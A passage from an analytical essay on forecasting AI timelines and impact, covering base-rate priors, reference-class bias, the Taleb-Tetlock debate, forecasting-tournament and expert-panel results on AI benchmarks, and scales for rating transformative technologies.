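A comment under *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argues for a higher estimate. If the number of people interested in AI forecasting keeps growing until AGI arrives, most of them will live close to its arrival, so someone interested in it now should expect AGI to be near. But supporters of any growing field could have used the same argument to conclude that success was near, including supporters of fields that later failed.

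The more serious limitation is that the model leaves out what AI systems can do. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were far from AGI. His report came out in March of that year, before most of the progress in large language models. Reapplying the calendar-year formula at the end of 2025 would lower the yearly chance from 1 in 364 to 1 in 369, whatever AI systems could do by then. Davidson has since turned to more specific questions. Forethought's *Tom Davidson* lists a 2026 article in which he argues that data shortages will slow but not prevent an intelligence explosion, the runaway form of the feedback loop that AI Impacts considered.

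### What a list of surprises leaves out

A reference class of "surprises that mattered" is an obvious choice for someone who wants to know whether AI will be another one, but it can't provide a base rate. It omits the surprises that didn't matter and the expected technologies that did. Suppose that a historian could classify all 1,000 inventions of some period:

| | Mattered | Did not matter |
|---|---|---|
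| **Surprising** | 10 | 90 |
| **Expected** | 40 | 860 |

In this period, 10 per cent of surprising inventions mattered, compared with about 4 per cent of expected ones. Even so, four-fifths of the inventions that mattered were expected. A list of surprises that mattered would contain only the ten inventions in the top left cell, which is not enough to calculate any of these proportions.

Now suppose there were 990 forgotten surprises instead of 90. The list would still contain the same ten inventions, but only 1 per cent of surprises would have mattered, and expected inventions would have been more likely to matter. We therefore can't even tell from the list whether being surprising makes an invention more or less likely to matter.

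Examples of the missing cases are easy to find. Of the jumps AI Impacts had documented when it wrote about AGI, it thought nuclear weapons were arguably very important, but not high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars or somewhat faster aeroplanes. The automobile mattered but was expected, at least in the sense that people thought it was possible.

Sempere's sample avoids part of this problem, because Wikipedia's editors weren't looking for jumps. But a history of technology mostly covers things that worked, so his 24 per cent is a rate for successful technologies. Davidson's most informative class has a similar bias. He lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields achieved, in a median of 75 years. He then has to guess how far to lower f to allow for fields that failed. His class of transformative technologies also contains only successes, but there he divides by the amount of technological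 progress in history instead of the number of inventions, so he doesn't need to know how many inventions failed.

The mathematical conjectures are a better sample because AI Impacts did not choose them for their difficulty, and the data include conjectures that nobody has solved. But Davidson considers them the least relevant of his classes, because proving a theorem is probably not much like building AGI. Forecasters often have to choose between a class that resembles the new case and one that includes failures.

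A forecaster also can't assign AI to a class defined by results that are still unknown. Assuming that AI belongs among the surprises that mattered would assume what the forecast is supposed to determine. The class has to be defined by something observable beforehand, such as whether a well-funded field is trying to build the technology.

### Accurate forecasts and large losses

Even an accurate probability may be of limited use if most of the harm or benefit comes from a few extreme outcomes, though Nassim Taleb and Philip Tetlock disagree about how limited. Tetlock ran forecasting tournaments for American intelligence agencies and studied "superforecasters", the people who best estimated the chances of political and economic events.

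Taleb and Tetlock (2013), in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, distinguish "binary" predictions, about whether something will happen, from "vanilla" exposures, where the result can take many values. A prediction that a company will make a profit is right whether it makes one dollar or ten billion. In their opening, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, they point out that a few observers early in the twentieth century foresaw a war between the European powers, but virtually nobody foresaw that it would kill about twenty million people.

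*On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) describes a trader who expects the market to rise but bets that it will fall. If there is a 70 per cent chance of a 1 per cent rise and a 30 per cent chance of a 10 per cent fall, the market falls by 2.3 per cent on average, so the trader is right to bet on a fall even though a rise is more likely.

A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events given a 5 per cent chance happen 5 per cent of the time. Suppose a forecaster tells an insurer each year that there is a 5 per cent chance of a serious flood, and five floods occur in a hundred years. The insurer assumes that each flood will cost $10 million and charges $1 million a year for cover, so it expects to take in $100 million and pay out $50 million over that period. Four of the floods do cost $10 million each, but the fifth costs $200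 million. The insurer pays out $240 million and loses $140 million, although the forecasts were perfectly calibrated.

The insurer's mistake was to multiply the probability of a flood by the cost of a typical one. The size of this error depends on how quickly larger events become rarer. In the power laws that Taleb uses for grey swans, a smaller α means that extreme losses are less rare. For losses above a threshold K:

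expected loss ÷ (K × probability of exceeding K) = α ÷ (α − 1)

The true figure is 1.5 times the simple estimate when α is 3, three times when α is 1.5, and 11 times when α is 1.1. When α is 1 or less, the average is infinite. Taleb believes α is well below 1 for wars and pandemics. Deaths can't exceed the world's population, so the real average is finite, but it could depend almost entirely on the few worst events.

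### Tetlock's reply, and Taleb's

In 2022 Taleb and two colleagues called superforecasting a "masquerade" that claimed to assess extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that it was never meant to assess them. The forecasting tournaments were designed to improve intelligence analysts' judgements, so the organisers chose questions that would soon have an answer, about events that seemed to have a 10 to 90 per cent chance of happening.

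Tetlock and colleagues also argued that sensible precautions require estimates of probability. Taleb and his colleagues accepted that some claims of catastrophic risk are frivolous, but dismissing a claim requires judging it too improbable. Otherwise, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto a technology, such as genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. Tetlock and colleagues see their work as reducing false alarms for any given level of caution. In their illustration, superforecasters who want to catch 84 per cent of real threats must accept false alarms in 50 per cent of cases where there is no real threat, compared with 67 per cent for ordinary forecasters.

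In *The Probability Conflation* (2023), Taleb, Richman and colleagues denied that the two approaches were complementary and said that the 2013 paper had meant the exact opposite. The 2013 paper's abstract gives Taleb some support, since it warns that using yes-or-no bets to protect against open-ended losses can be disastrous. That warning shows that such bets are poor insurance, but not that the probabilities are useless for deciding which dangers to study or prepare for.

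Taleb and colleagues added that for extreme risks, a small error in an event's probability can mean a huge error in its estimated size. If α is 0.5, an event half as likely as another is four times as large. Forecasters who can't tell a 1 per cent chance from a 0.5 per cent chance therefore can't tell a disaster that kills a million people from one that kills four million.

Each side chose an example that suited its case. Taleb and colleagues asked what difference it would make to raise the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15 to 17 per cent. Tetlock and colleagues asked what a prudent American president would have done in late 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic had risen from 1 to 10 per cent. The pandemic example refutes the claim that better probabilities never help. But it assumes that forecasters could have detected the change, and Tetlock and colleagues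 concede that nobody had tested whether their methods of selecting and training forecasters work for such rare events.

Sempere and Davidson both estimated the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. A government can't tell from a 4 per cent chance of AGI by 2036 how much AGI would change the economy or how many people it might harm. Forecasters could ask about several thresholds, such as the chances that a disaster involving AI kills more than a thousand, a million or a hundred million people. Tetlock and colleagues accept that forecasts of the whole range of outcomes are needed for extreme risks. Taleb's objection would still apply above the highest threshold, where past cases are fewest and most of the expected harm may lie.

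## Surveys and tournaments on AI

Forecasters have recorded hundreds of dated predictions about AI. Many include probabilities, which older predictions about the aeroplane or the telephone lack. Researchers can use these predictions to measure how much a particular result surprised a particular group, without relying on anyone's memory. There is much less evidence about impact, because most of AI's effects on society still lie in the future. That evidence comes mainly from surveys that ask people to compare AI with past technologies.

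### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute put 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics to 169 subject experts and superforecasters, and encouraged them to try to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions that had known answers by 2025.

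Four of these questions concerned tests of AI. Three were about benchmarks: MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities that forecasters had given to the actual outcomes.

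| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The Olympiad result was surprising for its timing. Participants had to predict the year AI would win gold, so someone could be sure that it would happen eventually and still give 2025 a very low probability.

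A single unlikely event does not prove that the forecasts were bad, since about one in 43 events with a 2.3 per cent chance should happen. Four errors in the same direction are stronger evidence, but they are not independent, because anyone who underestimated how quickly language models would improve was likely to get all four questions wrong.

The same forecasters overestimated progress in clean technology. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. A general reluctance to predict rapid change therefore doesn't explain the groups' errors about AI.

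Across all scored questions, experts in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended existing trends, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that such rules do well when questions concern slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that do not happen, as many of these did. The median of all forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

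People's accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risks, so being right about the Olympiad does not show that someone's view of AI in 2100 deserves more trust.

### The expert panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey that the institute began in June 2025. The panel had 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, and the researchers also surveyed superforecasters and the general public. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that surveying the same people repeatedly may make it easier to distinguish real changes of opinion from noise.

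In late 2025 the panel forecast AI's best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported that the best model solved none of these problems without external tools. The median expert predicted 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that recent results suggest the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

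GPT-5.2 earned its score on problems from the third quarter of 2025. The problems change over time, so later models could score lower on a harder set, although the institute says the forecasting question will resolve to at least 33 per cent. A reader commented that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem was therefore worth almost 7 percentage points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the score runs from about 15 to 58 per cent. That makes 14 per cent look too low, but the result is only weak evidence of by how much. The reader added that four earlier models had solved only one problem each but three different problems between them, so comparing individual scores exaggerates how much AI as a whole had gained.

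The panel also forecast METR's time horizons. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a human expert would take to do the software tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. At an 80 per cent success rate, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours in April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

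The median expert expected AI to reach an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) estimates that this horizon doubles every 4.2 months. At that rate, it would go from 3.1 hours to eight in about six months, before the end of 2026. This is only an extrapolation, but it shows both groups expected progress to slow sharply.

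Superforecasters were more sceptical than experts about AI in 2022, but on this question they expected faster progress. The two groups' current forecasts therefore won't necessarily have the same errors as their tournament forecasts.

### A steep rise in one score

Surprised forecasters are not proof that a trend has broken. FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished mathematics problems, and those in its hardest part, Tier 4, can take experts weeks or months. The best score was about 5 per cent when Tier 4 was launched in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, according to the technology outlet QbitAI (2026) in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

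Between these dates, Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported a score of 31 per cent for GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI had access to 28 of the test's 48 problems, but the model did better on the other 20, solving half of them. This is evidence that it had not merely memorised answers.

The first and last scores are not strictly comparable. The first was on 50 problems and the last on a corrected set of 43, which Epoch released after finding errors in many FrontierMath problems. Those errors may have caused some of the early failures, but they are unlikely to explain most of such a large rise.

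A test score can rise abruptly even if ability improves steadily. Suppose that

chance of solving a problem = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

and that all the problems are equally difficult. If ability increases by the same amount each month, taking the score from 5 to 97.6 per cent in 14 months, the scores along the way are:

| Month | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5% | 18% | 48% | 79% | 94% | 97.6% |

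The score rises by 13 points in the first three months and by 30 in the next three, although ability grows no faster. A straight-line forecast from the early gains would be far too low by the sixth month.

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a Capabilities Index, which is less affected by any one test becoming too easy or too hard. It estimates that the best score has grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Progress on this measure was therefore fairly ordinary during the period in which Tier 4 went from nearly unsolved to nearly complete.

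In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimates that the index grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024, at roughly 15 points a year instead of 8. Participants in the 2022 tournament may have underestimated AI partly because of this later acceleration. But by September 2026 the index was only about two years ahead of the old trend, and AI Impacts requires a jump of at least ten years to count as a discontinuity.

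Epoch launched this index in 2025, so nobody could have used it in 2022. Its steadiness doesn't show that people at the time had a reliable trend to extend, and the same is true of the smooth curves that historians find after other great changes. But the index is evidence that forecasters can be badly wrong even without any single leap in the technology.

### Silver's Technological Richter Scale

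The statistician and writer Nate Silver compares the impact of inventions on a scale modelled on the one for earthquakes. The blogger thezvi quotes the definitions from Silver's book *On the Edge* (2024) in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. Each level represents ten times the impact of the one below, and inventions at each level are correspondingly rarer. Levels 1 to 4 range from a passing thought in the shower to an invention that somebody pays for.

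| Level | Description | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Commercially successful and important in its category | The leading brand of windscreen wipers |
| 6 | Technology of the year | Post-it notes, video recorders |
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Automobiles, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, printing |
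| 10 | Start of a new epoch for the planet | AI taking humanity's dominant position |

Silver also puts nuclear weapons at Level 9. He concedes that they may have little visible effect on daily life, but argues that they were the first invention with the potential to destroy humanity. So a technology can rank high on his scale for what it might do as well as for what it has done.

The scale has no unit, so there is no way to settle disagreements about placements. thezvi objects that Silver puts blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, at Level 7 but the microwave oven at Level 6. In a poll thezvi ran, readers overwhelmingly preferred several Level 6 inventions to blockchain. Before GPT-5 existed, he also thought that AI would reach Level 8 even without major improvements, because people had used only a small part of what existing systems could do.

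### Where forecasters place AI

The institute first asked its panel in mid-2025 what level AI would reach by 2040, and repeated the question in April and May 2026. These were the average probabilities in 2026:

| AI's impact by 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Level 7 or below | 30% | 34.5% |
| Level 8 | 35% | 34% |
| Level 9 | 24% | 23% |
| Level 10 | 11% | 8.5% |

The average expert gave AI a 70 per cent chance of mattering at least as much as electricity or the automobile, up from 63 per cent in 2025. The survey places the Industrial Revolution at Level 9, and experts gave AI a 35 per cent chance of reaching that level or higher. This is far above Davidson's base-rate estimates for AGI, though he was estimating a different event and deliberately ignored what current systems could do.

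According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts who answered both times raised their average level from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25. About three-quarters of the experts and superforecasters changed their answer by no more than one level. Another 15 per cent moved up by more than that and 11 per cent moved down, so not everyone concluded from AI's progress over those nine months that it would matter more.

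An average level can hide most of the expected impact. If each level really means ten times as much, and a Level 8 technology counts as 1, the experts' probabilities imply an average impact of about

0.35 × 1 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.11 × 100 = 13.75

The lower levels add almost nothing. About 80 per cent of the total comes from the 11 per cent chance of Level 10, so a small disagreement about that probability changes the total more than a large one about Level 8. Taleb raised this difficulty about extreme outcomes. Silver's tenfold steps are also a rough analogy, so the total is not a serious estimate.

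The deadline also affects the answer. Electricity might not have qualified for Level 8 twenty years after Edison's lamp, when few homes or factories used it. A low rating for AI in 2040 could therefore mean that a forecaster expects little impact, or expects a large one after that.

The institute will never score this question, because it considers the answer inherently subjective. In a related question, the panel described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI's capabilities by 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description at that time. Murphy and colleagues report the average answer for rapid progress, 23 per cent, as the probability of rapid progress. But someone certain that 23 per cent of panelists will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as someone who sees a 23 per cent chance that all of them will and otherwise none will.

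The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates of small probabilities. In 2023 the institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5 per cent. When it asked for the odds as "1 in X", the median was about 750,000 times lower.

### Levels of transformative change

In *The transformative potential of artificial intelligence* (2022), Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone classify AI by the breadth and depth of the change it could cause. They require the change to be "practically irreversible", meaning that society could not easily go back to how it was.

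| Level | Kind of change | Past examples |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Irreversible change mainly in one area, such as warfare | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Irreversible change to most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | Change great enough to alter how people measure human progress, or to reverse trends that seemed irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

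Nuclear weapons are at the lowest of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's levels, which are based on how much of society a technology changed, but near the top of Silver's scale, which is based on how much harm it could do. Someone who worries about AI mainly as a weapon could reasonably rate it very differently on the two scales.

Two people could agree that transformative AI is likely while expecting very different things, because the term has more than one meaning. Forecasters often use it for AI whose effect would rival that of the Industrial Revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call AI with that much effect "radically transformative", and use "transformative" for AI that matters as much as electricity did.

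The past examples are easier to classify than AI because their effects are known. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone ask only whether a technology has the *potential* to cause such change, so AI can be classified before it has done so. That classification depends on a forecast, and AI's current capabilities are not enough to determine its level.

### Is AI a black swan?

Someone who calls AI a black swan can point to the 2.3 per cent chance superforecasters gave the Olympiad result and the large impact many experts now expect. In Aven's terms, AI was something forecasters knew about but thought too unlikely to matter soon.

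Other forecasts from the same tournament count against this. Experts gave the QuALITY result a 43.5 per cent chance, so it was hardly outside regular expectations. The leaders of AI companies have predicted much faster progress than the panel did. Murphy and colleagues quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. People who believed him would have been surprised if progress had been slow.

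The case for calling AI a black swan would be weaker still if historians found well-reasoned forecasts from before the recent boom that gave substantial probabilities to roughly what happened. It would also fail if AI's eventual impact were modest, which the panel considers quite possible. Taleb's third criterion, that people make the event look predictable afterwards, can't be judged for effects that haven't happened yet. For the test results, the recorded probabilities will at least make it harder to claim that everyone expected them.

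### A long-expected technology at a surprising time

By Clarke's own test, thinking machines were expected, although the dates he gave for them spanned almost ninety years. The Olympiad question also took the possibility for granted and concerned only the year. On this view, AI resembles the aeroplane, which in 1903 surprised even people who were sure that someone would eventually fly.

Whether an advance in AI seems early or late depends on whose forecast is used. Clarke at one time expected ultra-intelligent machines by 2001, so for him they were late. Several results came early for forecasters in 2022. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that surveys of AI researchers have also moved towards earlier dates. The first survey it describes put the chance of human-level AI by the middle of the century at roughly 50 per cent.

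The panel's forecasts for AGI are less dramatic than its test results might suggest. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of economically useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of 2039 or earlier. Multiplying these gives roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050 and 20 per cent by 2039. AI could pass many tests earlier than expected and still reach this standard at about the time people had long predicted.

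Timing would be the wrong explanation if most of the surprise about AI came from something else. People in 1960 may have imagined intelligent machines but not one that learned by predicting the next word in a large collection of text. If historians conclude that this method, or what people did with it, was the main surprise, AI would look more like the internet than the aeroplane. The timing explanation would also be weaker if the dates in a fair sample of old forecasts were about right.

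### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject the picture of AI as a separate, superintelligent species. They consider electricity and the internet normal too, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, describes their view as placing AI among general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the car.

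The argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan, depends on separating what AI can do from what people do with it. Developers may improve a model quickly, but companies still have to build useful products, and people and institutions then have to change how they work. Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades". The obvious precedent is the delay between the first electric motors and factories redesigned around them.

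By contrast, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in August 2025 that AI's effect would be ten times bigger than that of the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times faster. The panel's median forecasts for adoption are closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Experts expected generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4 per cent in late 2024. That is a rapid increase, but it would leave more than four-fifths of working hours unassisted. One panelist compared the economy to world shipping, where a large increase in traffic makes a bottleneck in the Suez Canal much more costly. Similarly, speeding up some work with AI may expose bottlenecks in steps that AI can't yet speed up.

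Large changes in employment, output or scientific progress across many industries at once, within a few years of a new capability, would count against the claim that effects will be slow. So would a fast takeoff, in which AI quickly improves itself far beyond human ability, since Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject that scenario. Good test scores alone do not refute the claim, and neither would the panel's scenario of rapid progress, which describes capabilities and not adoption.

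However, their later essay *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* makes the thesis harder to test. It describes the core of the thesis as a way of understanding cause and effect between AI and society, not a prediction of any specific impact, and calls this a "very weak claim". If so, a wrong forecast about jobs might not count against the thesis. The prediction that effects will take decades is riskier and more informative, because a historian could eventually show it to be false.

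Some critics accept much of the prediction but reject the label. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But she thinks AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Evidence of slow adoption would not refute this, because agriculture took thousands of years to spread, yet ranks at Level 9 on Silver's scale.
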